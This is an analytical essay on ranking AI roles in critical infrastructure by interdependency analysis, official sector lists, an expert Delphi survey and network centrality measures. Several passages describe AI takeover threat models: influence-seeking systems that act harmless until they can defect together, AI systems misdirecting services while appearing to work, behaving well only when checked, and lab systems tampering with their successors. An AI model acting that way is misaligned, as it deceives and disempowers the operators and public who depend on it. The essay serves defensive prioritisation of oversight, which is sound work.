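# Ranking AI Leverage Points with Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis

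## The question and the terms it needs

Critical infrastructure is the set of services and assets whose loss would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, such as electricity, drinking water, telephone networks and payments. These services depend on each other. A water company needs power for its pumps, and a power company needs telephone lines to direct its repair crews. Interdependency analysis is the study of these links. Governments use it to decide which services to protect first, and analysts base it on lists of critical sectors, measures of networks, economic models and records of past failures.

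AI systems now do some of the work in these services, from forecasting demand to ordering supplies, and armed forces use them too. If many of those systems stopped serving their operators at about the same time, the damage would depend heavily on which functions they performed. It is far from clear that methods built for pipes and cables can identify the functions that matter most, because those methods describe how services break, and an AI system that turns against its operator may also keep the service running and control it.

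### Many AI systems defecting at once

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of such an event in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his account, developers train AI systems by searching through huge numbers of candidate behaviours and keeping whatever scores well. Some candidates may be influence-seeking, acting to enlarge their own reach. These would score well too, since doing a job well is a good way to receive more responsibility. Testing may not weed them out, because if operators give responsibility to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems.

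On this account, the AI systems would earn money and give sensible advice for years, while people automated more and more, until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. At that point the systems would lose their incentive to behave well. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery first becomes impossible. A few systems go wrong, and the disturbance exposes others to conditions unlike those of their training, so they go wrong too. He also describes a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, thought its wording played down the military side, because by then any army that mattered would consist of machines.

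Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems could be dangerous because of their numbers, even if they were no smarter than people. They would need human-like skills, a goal of disempowering humanity, and a population about as large as the human one. The population is the easiest of these conditions to meet, since developers can copy software quickly. Together, the two essays describe what can be called correlated defection, in which many AI systems that already perform economic and military functions stop serving their operators at about the same time.

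This is one story among a great many, and Christiano concedes that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Wei Dai, in the first comment under the essay, doubted that any single scenario could cover most of the probability, and he worried that readers would remember a vivid story and come to take it for the main danger. These objections count against ranking AI functions by walking through Christiano's plot and noting which systems appear in it. They count for less against a ranking based only on the assumptions that AI systems hold many functions and that a lot of them go wrong together. At least one of Dai's alternatives meets those conditions. In it, some countries let a single AI run their whole economy, and it eventually turns on everyone. A ranking does have to assume wide deployment, which Christiano notes becomes less likely the faster AI progresses.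 In a fast enough case, the trouble would start inside one AI laboratory, where a ranking of functions across the economy would be of little use.

AI systems need ranking because people can't supervise all of them closely. A water company with forty AI systems may have enough staff to rehearse manual operation for only three of them, and enough money to test only a handful against deliberate misuse. Infrastructure analysts face the same shortage. In *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit call the work complicated, time-consuming and costly, and they advise surveying a region broadly first, then inspecting only the most critical sites in detail. For AI, the matching decisions are where to keep a person checking the output, where to pay for a fallback, and which systems to test most rigorously.

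### Where interdependency analysis comes from

In July 1996 an executive order set up the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection to study physical and electronic threats to American infrastructure. It had places for ten members from the federal government and ten from outside it (Federal Register, 1997). The covering letter of its report, *Critical Foundations* (1997), describes the infrastructures as the nation's "life support systems". The commission found no threat serious enough to justify fear of an imminent national crisis, but it thought that vulnerabilities were growing steadily and that a personal computer and a telephone connection to the internet were enough to cause harm.

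Two of its conclusions shaped the field, and *System and Sector Interdependencies*, a chapter in a handbook on homeland security, restates them. The first is that a disturbance could cascade into a regional or national problem, and the second is that technical complexity could hide the links between services until a major failure exposed them. The second conclusion applies almost unchanged to AI. A hospital may not know that its oxygen supplier uses an AI system to schedule deliveries, or which company made that system.

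The vocabulary came four years later, in Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001). The paper cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and California's long power crisis to show that trouble in one infrastructure reaches others, and it sets out six dimensions for describing such trouble. Two of them, the type of dependency and the type of failure, bear most directly on AI. Lewis and Petit report that this taxonomy is still the most widely used in homeland security, and they argue that later schemes add nothing it lacks.

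A dependency runs one way, as when a water company needs electricity, while an interdependency runs both ways, as when the power station also needs the water company's cooling water. Writers often use the words interchangeably, but true mutual dependency seldom occurs, according to *Interdependency*, an entry in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection. In practice, analysts map the one-way dependencies and look for pairs that form a loop.

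### Four types of dependency

A physical dependency exists when one service needs the material output of another. A Penn State World Campus course on health care infrastructure reprints the 2001 definitions, with their example of a railway that brings coal to a power station, which in turn supplies the railway with power. For AI, the clearest example is the data centre, the building full of computers on which an AI system runs, which stops running without electricity.

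A service has a cyber dependency when it needs information that arrives through an information network. Power grids, for example, rely on control systems that collect readings from distant equipment and send instructions back. A grid operator might also depend on an AI system's demand forecast to decide each evening which power stations to start. If that system runs in a data centre supplied by the same grid, the two types of dependency form a loop in which the grid supplies the AI system with electricity and the operator receives forecasts from it.

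Geographic dependency is unusual among the types of dependency because the services involved need nothing from each other. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut power, data and traffic. Similarly, a fire in one data centre can stop the AI systems of two unrelated firms. Firms whose systems are copies of the same model are linked in a similar way without sharing a location, but the 2001 scheme predates such systems and has no class made for this case.

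Logical dependency covers the remaining links, which in practice mostly run through decisions. When petrol is cheap, for example, more holidaymakers drive and the roads get congested. Rinaldi and colleagues attribute that link to human choices rather than to a physical process. AI systems can make such choices too. Suppose a power company cuts its price between two and three in the morning, and the AI systems that schedule work at dozens of factories and pumping stations all shift their load into that hour. The grid may then come under strain when everyone expected demand to be low.

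Many AI functions belong in this last class, since an AI system that buys, hires, schedules or sets budgets affects other services through its decisions. Researchers also understand this class least. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complained that analysts had pushed logical dependencies into a catch-all category of "human factors" and rarely included them in assessments. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, still described how to quantify them as under-explored. A ranking that uses only well-measured links will therefore tend to miss the links that an AI manager creates.

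### Cascades, escalations and common causes

Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2015), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, restate the three types of failure from the 2001 article. In a cascading failure, a disruption in one infrastructure makes part of another unavailable. They cite Rome in 2004, when a broken pipe flooded a telecommunications centre, which closed check-in at Fiumicino airport and cut off the electricity distributor's remote monitoring and control. In an escalating failure, one disruption worsens another that began independently, perhaps by delaying its repair. In a common-cause failure, two or more infrastructures fail at the same time from one cause. CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure* gives the example of a hurricane that blocks roads and damages telephone and power lines.

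A cascade is easy to confuse with a common cause because the damage can look the same. Suppose a town has a power company, a water company and a hospital, each of which uses AI systems. At nine in the morning, the power company's AI system cuts off electricity to the pumping station. The pumps stop, the hospital's tanks run down, and at noon the surgeons cancel their operations. This is a cascade, because each failure leads to the next. Now suppose instead that all three organisations bought systems built on the same model, and all three systems stop working at nine. The pumps stop and the surgeons cancel their operations, but here the failures have a common cause and did not spread from one organisation to another.

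Asking what would have helped distinguishes a cascade from a common-cause failure. A diesel generator at the pumping station would have stopped the cascade and spared the hospital. In the common-cause version, the generator starts and the pumps have power, but the system that should run them leaves them idle. The hospital has also lost its own AI system and would be in trouble even with full tanks. Defenders trying to prevent a cascade want to find the service that many others rely on, directly or through another service. For a common cause, they need to know how many services share the thing that fails, which a map of who supplies whom may not show. How often AI systems built on shared models fail together is an empirical question.

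Christiano's scenario contains all three types. The AI systems share an incentive to defect once recovery is impossible, which is a common cause. Each failure then pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions, which is a cascade. The failures also happen during a war or disaster that began for other reasons, and they escalate it. A method that models only cascades would capture only part of the scenario and would probably understate its speed.

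### Role, share, leverage and substitution time

The infrastructure vocabulary describes services. Four further terms describe what an AI system does inside one.

An AI role is a function that an AI system performs, together with the authority and access it has to perform it. Two systems can do the same work in different roles. For example, one might draft a purchase order for a buyer to approve, while the other places the order and pays the supplier itself.

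AI share is the fraction of a function's decisions or work that AI systems carry out. The fraction depends on how one measures it. If people still handle the large loans, for example, an AI system might make 90% of a bank's lending decisions by number but 15% by value.

Substitution time is how long people need to restore a function without the AI system that ran it. Continuity planners use a similar measure, the recovery time objective. Idaho National Laboratory quotes a planning standard under which organisations identify their time-critical functions and set this target for each. Organisations often meet the target by restarting the system that failed, whereas substitution time assumes that nobody can trust that system enough to restart it. Substitution time can also lengthen while the AI's role stays the same, if people lose their understanding of the system and its field. In the talk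 *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano pointed out that people who deploy an AI system today usually have to understand both quite well, and that AI may take over this work too.

Stergiopoulos and colleagues' scoring method helps show why the delay matters. They score the harm from a lost service from 1 to 9, and time on a ten-step scale that runs from 15 minutes to more than four weeks. If *I* is the worst harm, reached at step *T*, then the harm at an earlier step *t* is *I* to the power *t/T* when damage builds slowly, *I* × *t/T* when it builds linearly, and *I* × log(*t*)/log(*T*) when it builds fast. If the worst harm is 8 and arrives after two weeks (step 8), the score after twelve hours (step 4) is about 2.8 in the slow case, 4 in the linear case and 5.3 in the fast case. A manual fallback that is ready in twelve hours therefore prevents much more of the harm in some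 services than in others.

Leverage is how much an AI system could damage or steer by misusing a role before people could replace it. It depends on what the role permits and on the substitution time, which is how long replacing the system would take. A crude estimate of the damage is the daily loss if the whole function stopped, multiplied by the AI share and the substitution time. The figures below for the invented town are in arbitrary units.

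| Role | AI share | Daily loss if the function stops | Substitution time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering billing questions | 0.95 | 1 | 10 days | 9.5 |
| Scheduling water pumps | 0.60 | 20 | half a day | 6 |
| Sending repair crews to faults | 0.40 | 8 | 30 days | 96 |

Billing ranks first by AI share and the pumps rank first by daily loss, although operators still run the pumps by hand on some shifts and could take over within hours. The repair crews rank last by AI share and second by daily loss, but they have the highest product by a wide margin because their former dispatchers have left and the town would need a month to train others.

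The product is too simple. It assumes that harm grows evenly with time, which the growth curves contradict. It leaves out steering, even though a system that quietly sends crews to the wrong faults may do more harm than one that stops. It also scores each role as if everything else were working. Losing the crew dispatcher on an ordinary day means slow repairs, but if the pump scheduler is also down, it may be that nobody reaches the pumping station to start the pumps by hand. A good ranking of AI roles would have to reflect each role's authority, AI share, leverage and substitution time, along with all the types of dependency and failure that connect the roles.

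## Rankings by official lists and expert judgement

A defender deciding which AI roles to watch could start with what governments already consider critical. The United States keeps a list of critical sectors, the European Union requires its member states to name critical operators, and financial regulators in the EU and Britain have started naming critical technology suppliers. Researchers have also asked 272 AI experts to rate whole sectors of the economy by their vulnerability to AI risks. These sources are easy to use and carry some authority, but a list of critical sectors or companies may not rank them, and any ranking depends heavily on the question used to produce it.

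### Sectors, lifelines and functions in the United States

Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition is a pass-or-fail test, so it can't rank electricity above dams, for example. Presidents apply it by directive, naming the sectors and assigning each to a federal department. There are 16 sectors, including energy, communications, financial services and health care. The law firm Freshfields reprints the list with the department responsible for each, such as Homeland Security for chemicals and commercial facilities.

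The most recent directive on the subject is National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which the White House issued in April 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of Homeland Security that coordinates this work. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, a council of 30 departments and agencies reviewed the existing sectors before the memorandum was issued, considered adding new ones and moving parts of one into another, and reached consensus for the first time since 2013. The resulting list is partly a product of negotiation. Agreeing on which sectors matter most would have been much harder, since many of those agencies are responsible for sectors of their own.

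The lifeline designation comes closest to a ranking. The federal infrastructure protection plan of 2013 designated communications, energy, transport and water as lifeline functions because most other sectors can't operate without them. This creates two tiers, with the four lifelines above everything else. The plan doesn't rank the four against each other or measure how much more important they are than hospitals or banks.

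In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, which are things the country needs done, such as transmitting electricity, supplying water, settling payments and conducting elections, rather than industries. The list splits the energy sector into generating, transmitting and distributing electricity, refining fuel and several other functions. Functions suit AI better than industries do, since an AI role is itself a function.

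CISA's definition also suits AI better than the 2001 statute's. CISA counts a function as critical if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating, whereas the statute mentions only incapacity and destruction. CISA's wording plainly covers a payment system that runs on time but sends money to the wrong accounts, which the statute's wording arguably does not. However, CISA only sorted its 55 functions under four verbs (connect, distribute, manage and supply) and did not rank them.

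The 16 sectors have remained while some of the arrangements for protecting them have changed. NSM-22 made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the whole effort, acting through CISA's director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). In March 2025 an executive order told officials to review the memorandum, and Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* said it was unclear whether the memorandum's requirements would continue under the second Trump administration.

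The administration ended the legal framework under which companies and officials had discussed threats confidentially, the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reported in March 2026. The administration also proposed moving core functions to the states, which the Congressional Research Service said Congress could ratify or reject. In July, CISA set up a new family of advisory councils to replace the confidential talks. Their initial term is two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The number of sectors has stayed at 16 throughout.

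### Critical entities in the European Union

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, adopted in 2022, requires member states to identify by 17 July 2026 the individual operators that are critical in 11 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water, food and space. An operator qualifies if it provides an essential service, has infrastructure in the country, and would cause significant disruption if an incident stopped it from operating.

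National authorities judge how significant the disruption would be by considering how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long-lasting the effects could be, the operator's market share, the area affected, and whether alternatives exist. These factors are close to the ones that determine leverage. Duration and alternatives together roughly indicate substitution time, which the American definition omits. An authority could turn the factors into a score and rank its operators, but the directive requires only a yes-or-no decision. Each country also sets its own thresholds, so a company that counts as critical in one country might not in its neighbour. Operators that provide the same service in six or more member states again form a small upper tier.

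### Naming the suppliers

An official list of critical infrastructure can include a bank but omit the company that runs its computers. Financial regulators have begun to close this gap. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers to financial firms on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started from the registers that financial firms must keep of their contracts for computing and communications services, then assessed how critical each supplier was. Mondaq's *ESAs publish list of critical ICT third-party service providers under EU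 DORA* gives the criteria as a supplier's systemic importance, its part in supporting firms' critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace it. The list named 19 companies, which TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes as a mixture of large cloud companies, data centre operators, telecommunications firms and financial technology specialists.

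Under Britain's Critical Third Parties regime, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the recommendation of the financial regulators. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the test is whether a failure or disruption at the supplier could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The first designations came into force on 13 July 2026, and FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the four companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. More designations should follow, since Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme. The law sets no maximum number, but Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical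 third parties* reports that the Treasury expects to designate only a small fraction of the sector's suppliers.

Neither the EU's 19 companies nor Britain's first four include a company whose main business is AI models. At the start of December 2026, CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* confirmed this for the EU list, naming Anthropic and OpenAI among the missing. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies were interested in joining the regime and were likely to meet the criteria in future, but he gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later". The lists do include Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models, but because of their general importance as technology suppliers. No regulator has designated a company specifically for its models.

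Both regimes designate a provider only once financial firms depend on it. Francesco Mazzaferro, who runs the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board, told the same Paris event that AI companies would become eligible as financial institutions used their technology more widely. In Britain, Treasury guidance (HM Treasury, 2024) then allows around six months between a recommendation and a decision. Designation will therefore tend to come after banks have handed the work to AI systems, and perhaps after some of the people who used to do it have left. This timing makes it harder to keep substitution time short, because a manual fallback is easiest to maintain while those people are still there.

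A supplier may also be important without appearing on a list. Some companies missing from the EU list arguably meet the criteria, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025), which cites a global outage on the day the supervisors published the list. The proposed remedy is to look harder at the subcontractors of the companies already designated. That would matter for AI, since a bank may buy fraud-detection software from one firm without knowing whose model it uses.

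Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, raises a different worry about both regimes. Their rules address whether a service continues and whether firms could replace its parts, but an AI system can fail while it keeps running. Shelby's example is a model that scores loan applications for a lender whose customers gradually change. The model scores every application on time and all the monitoring looks normal, while its decisions get steadily worse. If the lender has defined failure as a certain number of hours of outage, this decline doesn't count as a failure.

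Shelby proposes that firms sort their AI dependencies by how critical and how replaceable each one is, and decide in advance how much error counts as failure. This is sensible for a system that drifts by accident, but would be less reliable against one that understood the check and behaved well whenever it was being checked.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

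The panel considered 24 AI risks, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing goals of their own, over the five years to 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they scored the vulnerability of 14 sectors from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Saeri and colleagues ordered the sectors by a weighted average across all the risks, which put Information and National Security at the top with Finance close behind. The medians they report are listed below.

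| Sector | Median | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4–5 | Disinformation, loss of privacy |
| National Security | 4–5 | Dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks |
| Health Care | 4 | Loss of privacy, discrimination, unsafe reliance on AI |
| Accommodation and food; agriculture and manufacturing; arts | 2–3 | Most risks |

Finance received similarly high vulnerability ratings for fraud, attacks on AI systems and safety failures. A rating counted as a consensus when at least 90% of the experts came within one point of the median and enough of them chose the median itself (more than 60% according to the main text, more than 50% according to the supplement). Experts agreed most about the highest- and lowest-ranked sectors and least about those in the middle, so small differences between middle-ranked sectors mean little.

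These ratings record what a group of specialists believed in late 2025. Saeri and colleagues caution that their panellists were experts on AI risk with no track record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that 79% came from Europe or North America. A more important weakness here is that panellists didn't need any knowledge of running infrastructure such as a grid or a port. Among those whose employer the study records, 102 worked at universities and 12 in government. The panel is probably better placed to judge where AI systems are spreading than what would happen if infrastructure failed.

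The overall ranking also mixes largely unrelated risks. Only two of the 24 come close to correlated defection: AI systems pursuing their own goals, and failures that arise when several AI systems interact. The rest include discrimination and the environmental harm from data centres.

| Risk | Broadcaster | Water company |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 5 | 1 |
| Loss of privacy | 4 | 2 |
| Discrimination | 3 | 2 |
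| AI pursuing its own goals | 2 | 4 |
| Failures among several AI systems | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The broadcaster comes first overall. On the last two risks alone, the water company is far ahead, averaging 4.5 to the broadcaster's 2. It is not known whether the real ratings would reverse in the same way, but anyone can check, because Saeri and colleagues have published their data. A defender using the study should start from those two risks and ignore the overall ranking.

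### Why the experts and the lifeline lists disagree

The lifeline sectors are energy, water, transport and communications, while the experts rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable. The two lists partly overlap on communications, because the study's Information sector includes telecommunications along with publishing, film and broadcasting. The other three lifelines share a single sector with shops and warehouses, called Trade, Transportation, and Utilities, so experts could not rate the power grid as more vulnerable than supermarkets. Saeri and colleagues don't mention this combined sector among either the most or the least vulnerable.

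The grouping is only part of the explanation, because the two exercises asked different questions. Officials chose the lifelines by asking how much else would stop if a sector stopped. Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable a sector is to AI risks. Elsewhere in the study, they define vulnerability as exposure (how far an organisation's people, operations and assets use or depend on AI) combined with how much harm the organisation would suffer. By that definition, a power company that uses very little AI should get a low rating even if a whole region depends on it, while a film studio that uses AI heavily could get a high one even though hardly anything depends on film studios. The experts sometimes mixed the two questions, and one wrote of sectors where failures have "immediate, large-scale consequences". Still, the study links low ratings to low use of AI, which fits the definition.

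In another part of the study, the experts rated types of organisation instead of sectors. They judged AI infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data, to be the least vulnerable of seven types, with a median rating of 2 for most risks. Britain's first list consists entirely of such companies. The rating and the list are consistent, because a cloud company may have little to fear from AI risks even though losing it would do its customers great harm.

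Leverage depends on both AI share and the harm that a day without the function would do. Exposure is a rough guide to the first, and lifeline status is a rough guide to the second. The product of the two measures would not mean much, because the gap between a rating of 2 and a rating of 3 has no fixed size and lifeline status is a yes or a no. It makes more sense to use them for different purposes. The expert ratings suggest where AI systems are already used enough to do harm. The lifeline list is probably the better guide for planning several years ahead, because a sector's use of AI can change within a year or two, while hospitals will still need electricity and water.

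### Trying the lists on AI roles

Suppose the invented town's billing assistant, pump scheduler and crew dispatcher, whose crude leverage scores were far apart, all belong to the water company. The American sector list gives them the same standing, since they are all in the water sector. CISA's functions hardly distinguish them, because all three roles contribute to supplying water. The EU directive would identify the company as critical but would not distinguish the roles within it. If a single supplier provided the models for all three, a DORA-style designation would pick out the supplier and still treat the billing assistant and the crew dispatcher alike. All of these official units are larger than a role, so they miss the differences that matter here, which are between roles inside one company.

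An AI system's role can also span several sectors. An AI purchasing system might place orders for a hospital, a supermarket chain and a power company. A different department would be responsible for each customer, and none would have a reason to add up everything the system controls.

Military command is almost entirely missing from the official lists. The American list has a defence industrial base sector, but it covers the companies that make equipment and supplies for the armed forces. CISA's functions include supporting defence with materiel, and the EU directive excludes public bodies whose work is mainly defence or national security. The lists exist largely to organise cooperation with owners outside central government, so they have little reason to include the army. This is a serious gap for a ranking of AI roles, since the breakdown in the quiet version of Christiano's story consists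 of military orders that nothing carries out. The Delphi study does better, because its National Security sector means the armed forces and ranked near the top. But that sector treats the army, navy, air force and marines as a whole, so an AI system that handles leave requests counts the same as one that assigns targets.

AI development fits these lists even less well, because none of them gives AI laboratories their own sector. In the United States, a laboratory would presumably fall under information technology, and in the Delphi study its work could belong under Information or scientific research. Saeri and colleagues treat AI developers mainly as a type of organisation. The experts judged that developers bear a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI risks but are only moderately vulnerable to them.

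The financial regimes would treat an AI laboratory as a supplier. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) states that British oversight covers only the services a company provides to the financial sector. AI systems that write code and run experiments inside the laboratory do not serve that sector, so they would stay outside the regime even if the Treasury designated the laboratory. Yet such a system might be able to tamper with its successors and, through them, affect every customer, which could make this one of the highest-leverage roles. Separate evidence is needed to establish how much of this work AI systems now do.

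### Lists as a way of assigning duties

Officials could fairly reply that these lists are meant to determine who has which duties, not to rank anything. In the United States, membership of a sector helps determine which companies will probably have to report cyber incidents to the government under a 2022 law. In September 2026, Brown, Brown and White (2026), in *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, advised companies to work out whether they belonged to one of the 16 sectors before the final rules expected that autumn. In the EU and Britain, designation brings a supplier under direct oversight. Lists used in these ways need clear boundaries and fairly stable membership. Ranking the entries would add little and might do some harm, because companies near the bottom could argue for lighter duties and a published ranking of the most damaging failures would be useful to an attacker.

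This defence seems to answer the criticism that the sector list doesn't rank dams against banks, but it doesn't excuse what the lists leave out. If the lists are meant to assign duties, a function that no list covers may have nobody responsible for it, and AI development inside a laboratory is close to that position.

The American government has also begun to move towards a ranking. CISA published a new strategy on 26 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that it shifts the agency from treating all hazards alike to focusing on the infrastructure whose disruption would have the worst consequences. CISA will also help the White House build a National Risk Register that identifies and quantifies infrastructure risks. Such a register would be much closer to a ranking than the list of 16 sectors is. If it scores only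 disruption, though, it will leave out the "corruption" in CISA's 2019 definition, and an AI system that keeps a service running while misdirecting it will score zero.

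## Rankings by position in a network

Official lists identify only whole companies or broad functions, but a map of connections can include single roles. The analyst draws a point for each substation, pumping station or AI system, draws a line wherever one affects another, and calculates a score for each point from the pattern of lines. This gives a complete ranking without a panel of experts or a negotiation between departments, and it needs very little data. Power engineers have tested such rankings against the physics of electricity, and in most tests the rankings did poorly.

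### Turning infrastructure into a graph

Mathematicians call this kind of map a graph. Its points are nodes and its lines are links. In a graph of a power grid, the nodes are usually substations and the links are the transmission lines between them. *Nodal vulnerability to targeted attacks in power grids* (Cetinay, Devriendt and Van Mieghem, 2018) uses two versions. In the simple graph, all links count the same and have no direction, and several lines between the same two substations become one link. In the weighted graph, each link also has a number for how easily the line carries current.

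The simple version leaves out most details, including which substations have a power station attached, how much electricity each town uses, and how close each line is to its limit. A graph of dependencies between services also needs arrows, because most dependencies run one way.

With AI systems, the analyst has to decide what counts as a link. Two systems could be linked whenever they exchange messages, or only when one can give the other orders. In the same company, the first definition might produce a dense network and the second a network with almost no links, and a system at the centre of one could be at the edge of the other.

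### Degree, closeness, betweenness and PageRank

A centrality is a score based on a node's position in the network. The simplest is degree, the number of links a node has, which suits influence that reaches only a node's immediate neighbours. Closeness is the inverse of the total number of steps from a node to every other node along the shortest routes, so a node that can reach the others in few steps scores high.

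Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest routes between other nodes. For each pair of other nodes, the analyst finds all the shortest routes and calculates the fraction that pass through the node, then adds up these fractions over all pairs. If a pair has two equally short routes and one runs through the node, that pair adds 0.5. The calculation assumes that every pair exchanges the same amount and that everything takes a shortest route, even if a slightly longer one has spare capacity.

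PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, scores a node highly if high-scoring nodes link to it. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, describe it as a random walk with restarts. A walker follows a random link out of the current node with probability *d*, and otherwise jumps to a node picked at random. A node's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there. In a network of *N* nodes, it equals (1 − *d*)/*N* plus *d* times the sum of the shares it receives from the nodes that link to it, where each node divides its own score equally among its outgoing links. A node's influence therefore fades with distance, because it is multiplied by *d* at each link and divided wherever there are several outgoing links.

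Sociologists developed the older measures to study groups of people. According to *A measure of centrality based on the network efficiency*, L. C. Freeman interpreted degree as activity, closeness as independence and betweenness as control in 1979. Later researchers have not always kept these meanings separate. *Exploring the raison d'etre behind metric selection in network analysis*, a systematic review, cites studies of disaster response that used degree to measure influence, importance and power.

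Betweenness has well over a dozen variants, according to *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), and they differ largely in their assumptions about what moves through the network and by which routes. Flow betweenness, for example, treats each link as a pipe. Newman points out a flaw in this variant in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*. If the links between two groups can carry only two units of flow, and both units can pass through two particular nodes, a third node may score low even though the route through it is just as short. Newman's alternative assumes that whatever is moving wanders at random over every route.

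### Eleven nodes

The measures can produce very different rankings, as an invented network of eleven nodes shows. Ten of the nodes form two groups of five, and each of these links to the four others in its group. The eleventh node, B, links to one node in each group and is the only connection between the groups.

| Node | Degree | Average steps to the others | Betweenness | PageRank (*d* = 0.85) |
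|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1.8 | 25 | 0.052 |
| Each of the two nodes next to B | 5 | 1.9 | 24 | 0.113 |
| Each of the other eight nodes | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.090 |

B has the lowest degree in the network and the highest betweenness. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs with one node in each group, and all their routes pass through B, so its betweenness is 25. Each node next to B lies between the four others in its group and the six nodes on the far side, so its betweenness is 4 × 6 = 24. The remaining eight nodes have a betweenness of zero because they lie on no shortest path between other nodes. PageRank, like degree, ranks B last, because a random walker spends most of its time inside the groups and only occasionally crosses between them.

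Whether B matters depends on what the links are for. If the nodes are villages and the links are roads, losing B splits the region in two. If the links are friendships and a rumour starts in the first group, B has little effect on how fast that group hears it.

### Why hubs became popular

Much of the interest in ranking infrastructure this way goes back to a physics paper, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). Albert, Jeong and Barabási built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, nearly every node had about the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had only a few links and a few hubs had a great many. They deleted nodes, either at random or starting with those that had the most links, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

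Deleting a random 5% of the nodes left distances in the scale-free network unchanged, while deleting the 5% with the most links doubled them. In the even network, the choice of nodes made no substantial difference. Albert and colleagues also tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing a random 2.5% had no effect on distances, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled them, and removing about 3%, most-linked first, broke the map into fragments. For a sample of 325,729 web pages, the breaking point was 6.7%. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* (2001) to the paper, and a later review by Albert and Barabási, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, gives the same two breaking points.

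The case for defending a network by protecting a few hubs depends on the network having hubs, which it doesn't if its links are spread evenly. It also depends on a narrow definition of damage. Albert and colleagues measured whether a route still existed and how long it was, but not how much it had to carry. That measure suits web pages, where the question is whether a reader can get from one to another, but it suits a power grid poorly, because the surviving lines can overload and fail in turn.

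### Three tests against power-flow models

When a substation fails, electricity redistributes over all the remaining paths at once, in proportions that depend on the electrical properties of the lines, rather than taking the next shortest route. Many simple models instead assign a failed node's load to its immediate neighbours. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, give a small example where, under the laws of electric circuits, the power flows through two other nodes and one of the neighbours ends up carrying none.

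Hines and colleagues simulated failures in 40 control areas of the eastern North American grid, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and in a standard 300-node test network. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or starting with those that had the highest degree, the highest betweenness, or the most or least power flowing through them. They measured the damage in three ways. Two used only the graph. These were the average distance between nodes and connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The third was the size of the blackout in a simulation that recalculated the power flows after each failure, disconnected overloaded lines and repeated until no more lines tripped.

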